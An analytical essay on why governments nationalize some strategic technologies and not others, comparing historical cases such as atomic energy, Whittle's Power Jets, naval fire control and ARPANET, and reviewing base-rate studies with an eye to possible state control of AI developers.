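# What Predicts State Takeover of Strategic Technologies

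## What counts as a state takeover, and which cases are compared?

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new federal commission the exclusive owner of every U.S. plant that could produce fissionable material in bomb quantities. Semiconductors, the chips that guide missiles and run most other modern weapons, have stayed with private companies. Both matter a great deal to national defense, so military importance alone cannot explain why governments take over some technologies and not others.

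### Takeover, partial takeover and release

Takeover means that the state owns, operates or holds a legal monopoly over the main domestic development or production of a technology. Release means that private firms own and direct the technology, even if the state funds, buys or regulates it. Partial takeover covers mixed outcomes, such as a company created by statute or a state monopoly limited to military uses.

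The definition of takeover includes operation because the party that owns a company often doesn't control it. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* counts a case as nationalization if either ownership or control clearly shifts to the government. One of its examples is the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which the War Department seized in September 1918 during a labor dispute. A definition based only on ownership would miss this case because the company remained private on paper, but federal money financed it, its profit could not exceed one dollar, and its managers lost nearly all say over operations.

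### The steps between private and state ownership

In procurement, the mildest form of state involvement, the state buys what it needs by contract and the seller stays independent, at least in law. The Department of Defense spent $440.7 billion on contracts with domestic suppliers in fiscal year 2023 (Nicastro 2024, *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, Congressional Research Service). The federal government is effectively the only buyer for most defense products, so a contractor with no other customers has little room to refuse it. Procurement still counts as release, because shareholders own the firm and its managers run it.

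Reporting requirements give the state information but no power to make decisions. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make AI companies report on their training activities, safety test results and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That order is no longer in force, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

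A license goes further because the owner needs permission to act. Under the 1946 act, nobody could transfer more than a trivial quantity of uranium or thorium removed from the ground without a license from the commission. Classification restricts what a firm may disclose, and therefore whom it can sell to and hire. According to Nicastro, about 12,500 contractor facilities in the United States are cleared for classified information, and the firms that run them must obtain security clearances for their staff and maintain secure premises.

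The government can intervene in a firm's production through priority orders. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a firm to fill defense orders before all others, and officials use this power routinely. Title I also gives the president two stronger powers, to make a firm accept a contract and to allocate materials, services and facilities. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. It has seldom used allocation since, although the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein considers it an open question whether the government can compel a company to supply something it does not already make.

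Whether an equity stake counts as a state takeover depends on its size. In 2025 the U.S. government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That purchase leaves private managers in charge. During World War II the government took 98% of General Aniline & Film, a German-owned chemicals company, which amounted to state ownership, and it kept the stake until 1965.

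In another arrangement, the state owns the plant and a contractor runs it. During World War II, the federal Defense Plant Corporation paid for factories, kept the title and leased them to private operators, who could buy them after the war. The journal American Affairs traces today's government-owned, contractor-operated plants to this scheme. The Army still buys most of its ammunition from five such plants, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. Nicastro notes that by the end of the 1950s government-operated facilities produced less than 10% of American defense equipment, but the state may have owned a larger share of production, because contractors can operate government-owned plants. Contractor-run plants amount to a takeover if they produce most of the country's output of a technology, but not if they supplement a larger private industry.

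State monopoly is the most extreme form of takeover. The 1946 act made it unlawful for anyone else to own plants for producing fissionable material, apart from small research facilities, and gave the commission ownership of all such material in the country. The commission could still hire contractors to run its plants, so a legal monopoly does not require the state to use its own employees. A government can also loosen its monopoly, and the later version of the law in the U.S. Code (2010) exempts facilities that the commission licenses.

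Writers on AI policy use the term soft nationalization for state influence over private developers through contracts, reporting duties, release controls or equity stakes, without ownership of the firm. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how such influence could build up in the United States. Officials would first gain visibility through mandatory reports and tests of new models, then a say over which systems a company may deploy and who may use them. Classified development work and government priority in the supply of computing hardware and power would follow. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if these measures fell short, or after a crisis. The essay treats soft nationalization as already under way and the main contest as being over who has the authority to release a powerful model.

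Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, floated a 5% public stake in each leading AI developer, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). With a stake of that size, the companies would still count as cases of release, not takeover.

Soft nationalization could still go far enough that partial takeover would be the better description. Release requires that private firms direct the technology as well as own it. A company would no longer meet that condition if a government made the final decisions on what it builds and to whom it sells, whoever owned the shares.

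### What makes a technology strategic

Governments have applied the word "strategic" to steel, soybeans and social media. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, try to give it a definite meaning. In their theory an asset is strategic when private firms and individual military services, left to themselves, will not manage it in the way that best serves the nation against its rivals. They express this as a product of three factors:

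*strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization*

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. For example, a firm that pays for basic research captures only part of the gain, so it does too little of it. In this formula, "nationalization" is the degree to which the cost or benefit falls on one nation and not on its rivals. It does not refer to state ownership.

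Because the factors multiply, the product is zero if any one of them is zero. The M240 machine gun is essential to American infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy such a weapon, so it involves no externality large enough to need a national leader's attention. ITER, the international fusion reactor project, has enormous barriers to entry, but its findings will spread among many countries, so it fails on the third factor.

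Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality. The cumulative logic applies where early leaders build advantages that latecomers cannot easily overcome. Aircraft engines are their main example. At the time of writing, Chinese defense firms still trailed the top producers despite government support, because research costs are high and the necessary skills take a long time to develop. The infrastructure logic applies where an asset benefits the whole economy or the whole military, but its builders receive only part of the benefit. Between 1850 and 1890, American railroads opened new markets for farms and factories and let workers move. These benefits were worth far more to the country than the railroad companies could charge for them. The dependency logic applies to essential goods that a hostile power could cut off. Before World War I, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates,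 the raw material of explosives, and the British naval blockade cut Germany off from them during the war.

The theory identifies which assets deserve attention from the top of government, but not what form that attention should take. Ding and Dafoe classify integrated circuits as strategic from 1980 onward, yet private firms make them. They also note that nuclear weapons may score low on externality because states have already taken full control of them. On this view, takeover is one way to deal with an externality, alongside subsidies and export controls. A high strategic level therefore helps identify technologies worth comparing, but does not explain why the state came to own some of them.

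### The six variables

Six variables might explain the difference. Each gets a yes or a no for each technology. Ding and Dafoe make the same simplification in their table, which uses ones and zeros for quantities that vary by degree.

| Variable | Counts as present when | Time of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (state) | A state body first made the technology work, or a private or university team did so under a state contract | Birth |
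| Military salience at birth | Armed forces saw a direct and important use for it | Birth |
| Wartime emergence | Its makers developed it, or first scaled it up, during a major war | First choice |
| Capital intensity | Building it at scale cost a great deal in absolute terms, or more than private investors would fund | First choice |
| Need for secrecy | Most of its value to the state would disappear if rivals had it too | First choice |
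| Civilian market | Buyers outside the military already wanted it in quantity | First choice |

"Birth" is when the technology first worked. "First choice" is when a bill, an executive order or a formal proposal first raised the possibility of state ownership or monopoly. For radio, the government faced such a choice before the wartime seizure of 1917, when a 1916 bill would have given the Navy control of the whole industry. If nobody ever proposed a takeover, the first choice is dated to the start of large-scale production.

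Using these dates guards against hindsight. Armed forces find uses for almost any technology they have owned for ten years, so a later judgment of military salience would partly measure the effects of takeover. The civilian market must also be judged at the time of the decision. Private firms now sell chips to nearly everyone, but that market developed after the decision to leave chips in private hands, so it cannot have caused that decision. Congress wrote in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that the effect of civilian atomic energy could not yet be determined, so the civilian market for atomic energy counts as absent in that year.

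A state contract counts as a state origin because the state ordered the particular technology and paid for it. A general research grant does not count, because otherwise most university science since 1945 would have a state origin. The two world wars count as wartime, but the Cold War does not. It lasted four decades, so including it would classify nearly every later technology as emerging in wartime, and the category would not help distinguish between them.

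Capital intensity can mean how much a technology costs or whether private investors are willing to pay for it. A national telephone network is expensive, yet private investors paid for one. A munitions plant may be far cheaper and still attract no private money if investors expect it to be worthless once the war ends. The Defense Plant Corporation existed to take on that risk. Where the two readings differ, the record should include both.

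Secrecy is the variable most easily confused with the outcome, because classifying a technology is itself a step of state control. A technology therefore cannot count as needing secrecy merely because officials classified it. It counts if enemy access would destroy its value, as when an enemy learns to read a code. Penicillin does not count, because it cures a wounded soldier whether or not the enemy also has it.

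Five of the variables should make takeover more likely. A large civilian market should make it less likely, since private buyers give firms a reason to invest without the state and to resist takeover.

The outcome is whether a takeover happened and how many years it lasted. The years are counted from when the state acquires ownership, operation or a legal monopoly until private firms again own and direct the main part of the field. Duration is included because takeovers vary greatly in length. President Roosevelt's seizure of the railroads in December 1943 lasted 19 days, while the American subsidiaries of German and Japanese companies that the government seized in World War II stayed in federal hands for a median of seven years, by Hanna's figures.

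### The sixteen cases

Five of the technologies were in use by the end of World War I: radio, the telephone and telegraph (counted as one case), nitrogen fixation (turning nitrogen from the air into compounds for fertilizer and explosives), naval fire control (machinery that calculates how to aim a warship's guns) and aircraft. Another five emerged or first reached large scale around World War II: jet engines, synthetic rubber, penicillin, atomic energy and electronic computers. The other six date from the decades after 1945: semiconductors, space launch, communications satellites, packet-switched networks (which cut messages into small blocks and route each one separately, as the internet does), modern computer-based cryptography, and recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another). The jet engine is a British case, naval fire control is British and American, and the rest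 are American, which limits how far any pattern among them applies to other countries.

The comparison leaves out railroads, coal and steel, although American presidents ordered the seizure of all three. Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917, after the competing companies had let the network decay and some had refused to work with the wartime coordinating board, and with a strike looming. Roosevelt placed about 3,300 coal mines under federal control in 1943 after some 500,000 miners walked out, and Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills in April 1952 on the eve of a strike. Roosevelt also seized facilities of Montgomery Ward, a department store chain whose chairman would not honor union contracts. These presidents were trying to keep existing production going. The technologies were decades old, so the conditions when they were new, or a need to keep them from rivals,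 could hardly have prompted the seizures. This fits Ding and Dafoe's dating, in which the railroads' period of high strategic importance ends in 1890, a generation before Wilson's order.

The telephone and telegraph are borderline cases for inclusion. Both were established industries by 1918, and telegraph operators at Western Union were threatening to strike in the months before Congress authorized the takeover. The comparison includes them because Americans had argued about public ownership of both since they were new. President Ulysses Grant and several Postmasters General supported nationalizing the telegraph because they saw carrying messages as a natural extension of the mail.

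## What have earlier comparisons found?

Other researchers have compared past technologies to see how often governments controlled them, usually to forecast what will happen to AI. Their answers range from about a quarter of cases to every case. The answers differ mostly because the researchers define control differently, and partly because they chose different technologies.

### A base rate of 28%

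In 2024 a research fellow calculated a base rate for U.S. government control of important innovations, meaning the share of past cases in which such control occurred. The calculation used unpublished case data that AI policy researcher Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled. The data cover 27.5 innovations from 1880 to 2023, including general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy; ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build; and dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and hostile applications.

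The fellow treated an innovation as government-controlled if the U.S. government could make at least half of the important decisions about its development and deployment. Regulation alone does not meet that standard, but a joint project with a private firm can. The automobile (1886) and the laser (1960) score zero, while the first synthetic virus, a poliovirus from 2002, scores one. The electronic computer scores 0.33 because several parties developed it under different arrangements. The scores total 7.7, or 28% of 27.5.

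The fellow then divided the cases by period and by cost. The government controlled 5.37 of 15.5 innovations (35%) during the world wars and the Cold War, and 2.33 of 12 (19%) in peacetime. It controlled 3 of the 8 high-cost innovations (38%) and 4.7 of the 19.5 cheaper ones (24%). An innovation counted as high-cost if its cost, as a share of the economy at the time, would exceed a billion dollars in today's economy.

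Government employees completed 22% of the innovations, and government contractors completed 6%. This distinction depends on some quick judgments. The fellow counted the scientists who built the atomic bomb in the wartime Manhattan Project as government employees, whatever their other affiliations. The University of Pennsylvania team built ENIAC, an early computer, under a military contract, but the fellow counted them as academics.

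The wartime category is broader than the wartime variable defined above because it includes the Cold War. The fellow conceded that this split mostly separates 1914 through the end of the Cold War from all other years. Something else specific to that period could therefore explain the difference, although many of the government's projects were explicitly linked to war.

### Could chance explain the differences?

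The gap between 35% and 19% looks large, but it rests on fewer than eight government-controlled innovations. Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. The test needs whole numbers, so the wartime figures become 5 of 15 and the peacetime figures 2 of 12. Suppose that war made no difference, and that the seven government-controlled cases fell at random among the 27. The probability that exactly *k* of them would fall in the wartime group is

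*P(k) = C(15, k) × C(12, 7 − k) / C(27, 7)*

where *C(n, r)* is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. There are 888,030 ways to choose seven cases from 27. Five of the seven are wartime cases in 198,198 of these, six in 60,060, and all seven in 6,435. Together these make up 264,693 combinations, or about 30% of the total.

This gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.3, meaning that if war had no effect, a wartime excess at least this large would still appear about three times in ten. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, and even six wartime cases out of seven would have missed that threshold, at about 0.07. The test does not show that war is irrelevant, because a list this short could have revealed only a very large effect.

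The difference by cost is even weaker. Rounded to 3 of 8 high-cost technologies and 5 of 20 cheaper ones, the data give a p-value of about 0.4. If the fellow had labeled one of the three expensive government projects as private, the government share of high-cost technologies would have dropped from 38% to 25%, almost the same as for cheaper technologies.

### What the 28% measures

The labels are also open to dispute. One critic pointed out that the airplane scores zero, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during World War II. Decoding the human genome scores zero too, although the U.S. government started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. The critic also objected that the list mixes broad fields, such as nanotechnology, with single experiments, such as redesigning a protein so that a virus can infect new hosts.

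The fellow replied that nearly all the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who scored the airplane by its inventors, the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. The critic answered that AI would then also count as free of government control, because McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt invented neural networks, the basis of today's AI, with minimal government involvement.

The fellow accepted that the data are inconsistent about which stage of a technology counts as its invention, using the scientific breakthrough in some cases and the first full deployment in others. But nobody knows which stage will matter most for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), so the fellow thought a mixture of stages was reasonable. Scoring government control at every stage and weighting the stages by importance would be ideal, but the fellow did not have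 time.

That defense may be good enough for a forecast of who will build a new technology, but it does not help to explain takeover. The data record only who controlled a technology when it was first developed. A technology that the Navy seized from a private inventor after ten years would score zero, while one that a government laboratory created and then handed over to industry would score one. The 28% is therefore closer to a base rate for state origin, one of the six variables, than to a base rate for takeover.

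*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a later paper by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, covers a revised set of 35 American innovations and uses a stricter definition. It counts a project as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and also acquired the result. By this definition, the government led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78% of megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1% of U.S. GDP).

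Most of these shares are well above 28%, even though the definition is stricter. One likely reason is that the earlier list included foreign inventions such as the automobile, which the U.S. government could hardly have controlled. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed these and added the megaprojects, most of which were government-led. Such base rates depend heavily on which technologies are included.

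They compiled the data for a workshop of six professional forecasters and five experts on U.S. AI policy. The participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. Their average estimate was 34%, compared with 59% (90% interval, 21% to 88%) from a statistical tool that gave all five classes equal weight. The participants gave only a 4% probability to nationalization, in which a project starts in a private laboratory and moves to a government one before it is finished. One participant noted that the historical data contained no cases of nationalization. The government-led projects in the data were mostly consortia and private contracts, so even the improved list is not enough to estimate how often the state takes a technology away from its private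 developers.

### How control shifts as a technology matures

A single score for each technology also hides changes over time. Leung (2019) proposed a model of these changes in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* The model covers technologies that could deliver great economic value across many fields and substantially affect national security. Its three actors are the state, which wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risk; firms, which want profit; and researchers, who want to pursue their research. Their power depends on research funding, the capacity to innovate, legislation and public concern.

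The model has three phases. In the first, emergence and promise, the state provides most of the funding because it tolerates more risk than firms do, and researchers make the crucial advances. In the second, commercialization and proliferation, firms become the main funders and the leading work moves into their laboratories. In the third, consolidation and contestation, the state depends on firms for the best technology and increasingly uses legislation to stop them from spreading it to adversaries.

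Leung tested the model on three American cases: aerospace from 1957, biotechnology from 1953 and cryptography from 1970.

| Prediction as the technology matures | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| State funding of research becomes less important | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| State depends more on firms' technology | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| State does more to stop firms from spreading the technology | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
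| State makes more use of legislation | No change | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Firms face more public criticism for selling to the state | Not observed | Not observed | Confirmed |
| Researchers clash more with firms over ethics | Not observed | Confirmed | Not observed |

The predictions about money and expertise held in all three cases. After the Cold War, for example, private investment in aerospace made up for the fall in state funding. The predictions about public opinion were much less accurate. Consumer-facing companies such as Apple responded to public concern about privacy, but less visible service providers cooperated with the National Security Agency (NSA).

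Aerospace fit the model worst, which Leung attributes mainly to the state's role as a customer. Nearly all aerospace firms need government contracts to survive, and in 2019 that still included newer companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin. Cryptography and biotechnology firms earned only a minor share of their revenue from the government. State funding stayed important for longer in aerospace, and the state had less need to develop its own innovative capacity because it was assured access to its suppliers' capacity.

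She also distinguishes technologies that began with defense priorities from those that began with civilian ones. In aerospace and cryptography, the state put security first from the start, while in biotechnology it initially pursued economic growth and security became central only later. This distinction resembles military salience at birth, and the state's importance as a customer is roughly the opposite of a large civilian market. Her cases therefore offer some support for both variables. However, she found the explanations after seeing where the model failed, and she considers the evidence too thin to test how far defense origins lead to stronger state control.

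The choice of cases also limits the model. Firms ended up with most of the capacity to innovate in all three, unlike in atomic energy, where Congress created a state monopoly. The model describes how the state's influence changes once firms take the lead, but it cannot explain why they never did so with the bomb.

### Nuclear technology beside three others

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organization RAND, compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four characteristics that affect how a technology can be governed.

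| Technology | Poses security or safety risks | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to compete in developing it | Has physical parts that a government can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only nuclear technology has a yes in every column. It stands out most clearly for its barriers to competing in development, a characteristic close to capital intensity. On each of the other characteristics, at least two of the other three technologies match it. This is consistent with the idea that expensive technologies end up in state hands. But because only one of the four technologies is a state monopoly, any feature unique to nuclear technology would appear to explain the monopoly.

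Vermeer studies governance in a wide sense, including the private bodies that set internet standards and the scientists who voluntarily paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s, and he was also not trying to explain ownership. He argues that governments find physical things, such as uranium and weapons tests, much easier to control than software or knowledge. This could help explain why a state monopoly was feasible for nuclear technology and why controls on encryption software failed. It does not explain why a state would want a monopoly, or why the state did not claim one over genetic engineering, which also involves physical materials.

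Two of Vermeer's answers, on genetic engineering and the internet, would probably be different today. He scores genetic engineering as it stood around the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for the new techniques, and he warns that the technology and the perceived threat have since changed. Anderson-Samways and Delaney drew their dual-use class from a list that included experiments on the mousepox and H5N1 influenza viruses, but they dropped these experiments because the work was not exclusively American. Vermeer answers no on security risks for the internet because its early developers did not foresee any overt threat to human safety or national security.

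### The claim that state control is universal

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint on the AI industry, Grogan (2026) makes the far stronger claim that governments have brought every dual-use technology that materially changed state power under their authority, and that they will do the same with AI. His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

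The claim covers only authority "in national security applications," and by control Grogan means control over strategic uses, not ownership of the underlying science. Nuclear technology began in a government program, and private companies have since worked with it only under strict regulation. The internet grew out of military-funded research, and commercial companies built the public network, but the government runs separate classified networks. The government licenses private space launch companies and is their most important early customer. Telecommunications companies built their own networks, and the state later regulated them and required access for national security.

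By Grogan's own account, only nuclear technology went through a state monopoly. The rest of his evidence is mostly procurement, licenses, access rules and separate government systems, all of which can leave private firms in charge. By this standard, even semiconductors are under government authority, because the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2023. His universal claim is therefore compatible with the 28% figure, which excludes mere regulation. It also fits Leung's finding that the state makes more use of export controls while firms overtake it in funding and expertise.

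Because the definition is so broad, hardly any evidence could count against the claim. A counterexample would be a technology that transformed military power without any government buying it, licensing it, restricting its export or building a version for its own use. Such a technology is difficult to imagine, since armed forces buy whatever gives them an advantage. The claim may well be true, but it cannot help distinguish atomic energy from semiconductors.

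Some disagreements remain whichever definition one chooses, including two about cryptography. The first is about where it came from. Grogan describes it as a commercial development that the government later restricted. Vermeer writes that encryption products began in the public sector, for national security purposes, and found commercial uses only later. Leung places its beginnings inside the NSA but notes that academic researchers founded modern cryptography independently. Cryptography had a state origin if the classified work counts, but if only the academic work counts, the answer depends on who paid for it.

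Grogan and Leung also disagree about who won the long dispute over encryption known as the Crypto Wars. Grogan concedes that the government lost, but maintains that it first established the principle that the state must have access to such a capability even when private parties hold it. Leung concludes that firms appear to have won on both main issues, because the government loosened its export controls and obtained only limited power to compel access to decrypted data. Grogan's claim fails here even under his broad definition, because the government did not secure the access he describes.

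## Does it matter who invented the technology?

Who invented a technology does not always predict whether the state takes it over. A state that builds a technology with its own money and staff already owns it, so keeping it takes no further decision, whereas it has to buy, seize or copy a private inventor's technology. This suggests that states would keep what they made and leave alone what others made. Atomic energy fits that pattern, since the U.S. government built the bomb and then kept the industry, but jet engines, naval fire control and packet-switched networks do not.

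### Power Jets

In 1929 Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, worked out that a gas turbine could drive an aircraft with its exhaust instead of a propeller. The Air Ministry told him the engine was impracticable for the time being because no existing material could withstand the heat and stress in the turbine. Two former RAF officers later offered to find investors in return for a quarter of the commercial rights each, and a London investment bank, O. T. Falk, raised the money. The partners registered their company, Power Jets, in March 1936.

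Power Jets was less private than it looked. The Air Ministry was a party to the founding agreement and lent Whittle to the company as chief engineer, free of charge. He was officially limited to six hours a week but worked on the engine full-time. Nahum's doctoral thesis on the British aircraft industry, *World War to Cold War* (2002), calls the company "almost a surrogate official project." Henry Tizard, the government's most trusted adviser on air defense, wanted very powerful engines so that fighters could wait on the ground for a radar warning and then climb fast. He supported Whittle and hoped private investors would pay, so that fewer people would hear of the work.

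From July 1939 the state met all of Power Jets' costs. Its annual spending rose from £12,000 that year to £523,000 in 1942, and its total reached about £1.3 million by the end of 1943, more than sixty times the private investment. The state also paid for and owned the company's factory. It spent another £1.5 million at Rover, the car company it had chosen to manufacture the engine, and got almost no usable engines. Power Jets and Rover quarreled constantly over who controlled the design. Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet factory in early 1943 and made the engine reliable.

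Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, decided that year to nationalize Power Jets. Whittle, then a socialist, had urged him to nationalize the whole gas turbine industry, but Cripps took only Whittle's company. He told the directors that unless they quickly agreed on a price, he would take back the factory, move the workers to a new state company and leave Power Jets with only its patents and other paper assets. The ministry refused arbitration, according to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline on a website about Whittle. The directors sold for £135,500. Investors who had put in cash or services received a little over three times their stake, but Whittle had already given up his shares.

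Cripps explained the purchase to Parliament in April 1944. He said that the country needed a permanent government-owned research center for gas turbines, and that labor and materials were too scarce to build one from nothing (Hansard, 1944, the official record of debates). Government funding alone does not seem to explain the purchase. A day later, Cripps said that several private firms were developing jet engines under government contract, in facilities that the government had largely supplied (Hansard, 1944). Those firms stayed private and were to receive the new center's results.

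State money therefore made the takeover of Power Jets possible, but it does not explain why Cripps singled out the company. Nahum, who worked from ministry and company papers, finds two motives. Officials wanted to end their quarrels with the company's managers, and Cripps wanted strong national laboratories to support the industry after the war. Whittle's memoir puts more weight on official neglect and unfairness, but Nahum disputes this view.

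The new state company also absorbed the turbine engineers of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory. Whittle still wanted to design complete engines and build trial batches, but the private engine makers Rolls-Royce and de Havilland would not cooperate on those terms. The minister of supply announced that the government would confine itself to research and leave manufacture to industry (Hansard, 1946). Sixteen of the company's engineers resigned. In July 1946 the company became the National Gas Turbine Establishment, which lasted until 1982, according to The National Archives' *Records of the National Gas Turbine Establishment and predecessors*.

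The laboratory's own engineers had worked since 1937 on a different kind of turbine engine, using a theory that the government scientist A. A. Griffith had published internally in 1926. A private manufacturer, Metropolitan-Vickers, built an engine from their work, and Nahum traces the main postwar Rolls-Royce engines back to it. The British state nationalized the company that a private inventor had founded but let private industry have the design that government scientists had begun.

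### Naval fire control

To hit a moving ship at long range, naval gunners must predict how its distance and bearing will change while the shell is in the air. Each rate of change depends on the other, so the prediction requires calculus. The British inventors Arthur Pollen and Harold Isherwood designed a machine to do it in 1906, the date given in Publishers Weekly's *Analog Superpowers*, a review of the main history of the case. Their system gathered the data, calculated the prediction and sent the result to the guns. The Hoover Institution's *Analog Superpowers* describes its core as the most advanced analog computer of the day.

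*Analog Superpowers*, by the naval historian Kate Epstein, argues that the British and American navies both pirated the system. In slides on the book, Epstein (2025) lists the obstacles to a sale. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, gave the inventors, Pollen and Isherwood, a development contract, but it feared depending on a single seller and had a rival inventor within the service, Frederic Dreyer. The Royal Navy copied the system, and did so again in the 1920s. Pollen and Isherwood eventually won compensation in Britain.

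The inventors fared worse in the United States, where Hannibal Ford's company, Ford Instrument, built fire-control machines for the Navy. In April 1918 Franklin Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, wrote the company a letter that Epstein describes as an indemnification, a promise to cover its losses from legal claims. When the inventors sued the government, the Navy refused to produce documents that would have shown how its equipment worked. The Court of Claims accepted the refusal in 1937, on the presumption that officials act in good faith.

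The inventors then sued Ford Instrument over six patents and asked to see its drawings. The Navy replied that it had bound the company to secrecy since its founding, had always stationed officers there, and controlled whether it could sell such devices to anyone else. In *Pollen v. Ford Instrument Co* (1939), the federal district court for the Eastern District of New York denied the request. The judge wrote that the company's position was "as though the Government were manufacturing the alleged infringing devices itself." He also noted that the patents had expired and that the inventors had offered little beyond allegations, although the drawings they had asked for were the evidence they lacked. Neither ruling compared the machines with the patents, so the claim of American copying rests on archival evidence.

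Ford Instrument remained a private company throughout, and the Navy never had to buy out the inventors. The government had granted the patents, but its secrecy rules then made them impossible to enforce. Officials obtained the technology without owning the firm, the factory or the patents.

### From ARPANET to the commercial Internet

A state that pays for a technology does not always keep it. The U.S. Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded ARPANET, the packet-switched network from which the Internet grew, but the government withdrew over about ten years. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes this transition, which Gerich helped run.

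The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds basic research, took over from ARPA in developing the Internet in the United States. In 1985 it opened NSFNET, a network linking six supercomputer centers, which soon became congested. In 1987 the NSF chose Merit Network, a Michigan organization, in partnership with IBM, the telephone company MCI and the State of Michigan, to rebuild and manage the network's backbone, its main long-distance links. The military dissolved ARPANET in 1990, and NSFNET inherited what remained of it, according to the history site Living Internet.

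NSFNET's traffic was by then doubling every seven months. In September 1990 the partners set up a nonprofit company, Advanced Network and Services (ANS), to manage a faster backbone. They moved the core equipment from universities and supercomputer centers to MCI's sites. By the end of 1991 NSFNET was a service running on ANS's national network, so the government was paying for a backbone it did not operate.

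Private firms were already selling Internet access when the NSF lifted its restrictions on commercial use of the network, which the University of Maryland's *Internet History* dates to 1991. In 1992 the NSF's governing board extended Merit's agreement by eighteen months, giving the agency time to plan a system in which commercial providers would carry the traffic. The NSF invited bids in May 1993 and early in 1994 chose three providers, including the telephone company Sprint, to run the exchange points where the new private networks would connect.

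The regional networks then had to leave NSFNET and buy service from commercial providers. All of them missed the original deadline of October 31, 1994, partly because the new providers were slow to set up connections and partly because the regional networks were reluctant to leave. Most chose MCI or Sprint, and the NSF helped pay for the new connections. The NSF shut down the backbone on April 30, 1995. In a notice that MacLennan (1995) forwarded to a mailing list in *GONE*, the program's director, Priscilla Huston, said that the same services could now be bought commercially.

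The government ended a contract and had no large state company to sell. Users could switch to other firms that could already do the work.

### Why origin is hard to score

In each of these cases, asking who invented the technology produces several answers.

| | Whittle's jet engine | Naval fire control | Packet-switched networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the idea? | An RAF officer, on his own initiative | Two private inventors | Researchers on military funding |
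| Who paid? | Private investors, then the state from 1939 | Private backers and the Admiralty | ARPA, then the NSF |
| Who employed the engineers? | Power Jets, although the RAF paid Whittle | Private companies | Universities, Merit, IBM and MCI |
| Who held the patents? | Power Jets and other firms, in a tangle | Pollen and Isherwood | Patents did not stop many vendors from selling compatible products |

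This comparison treats any state contract as enough to establish state origin, so a small payment can change the score. An Admiralty contract for trials of a machine that its inventors had already designed is much weaker evidence of state origin than ARPA's funding of a whole network. Computers are also hard to classify. The 28% calculation counted the team behind ENIAC as academics, but *Assessing the Role of the Federal Government* (Price and Siegel, 2019) places the machine's development at an Army laboratory working with the University of Pennsylvania.

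Patents offered the least protection. Pollen and Isherwood could not enforce theirs, and Cripps was willing to let Power Jets keep its patents because the company could do little with them during the war. Employment mattered more, since the ministry could threaten to transfer Power Jets' staff. Funding gave the state a claim, which Cripps used against Power Jets but not against the other firms working in state-supplied facilities.

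State funding is also too common to distinguish the technologies that states take over from those they release. Price and Siegel describe 40 major American innovations since World War II, concentrating on universities and federal laboratories. They find that many of the innovations with large commercial uses began with military and space agencies. However, they set out to describe products of federal research funding, so their 40 cases cannot show how often major innovations in general depend on such funding.

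The list includes transistors, integrated circuits, LED lighting, smartphones, lactose-free milk and disposable diapers, all of which private companies make and sell. Helping to pay for the research did not lead the government to keep them. Nuclear power is also on the list, so federal research money helped produce both the clearest American case of takeover and many technologies that the government released to private companies.

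### Who holds the working knowledge?

Who invented a technology may matter less than who knows how to build and improve it when the state most wants it. Teams of engineers hold this knowledge, and it can move far from the inventor. On this view, the state leaves a firm alone if nobody else can do what it does.

The jet engine supports this well. In late 1942 the ministry first proposed putting Power Jets under Rolls-Royce. One obstacle seems to have been that Whittle wanted to be chief engineer of the combined business, and Wilfrid Freeman, the ministry's chief executive, did not think he could put Rolls-Royce under Whittle's orders. By October 1944 Rolls-Royce was running the Nene, then the most powerful jet engine in the world, which it had designed and built in six months. The ministry could manage without an independent Power Jets but not without Rolls-Royce. During the takeover a member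 of Parliament asked whether the policy would also apply to important inventions owned by bigger companies (Hansard, 1944), but it was not extended to their jet engines.

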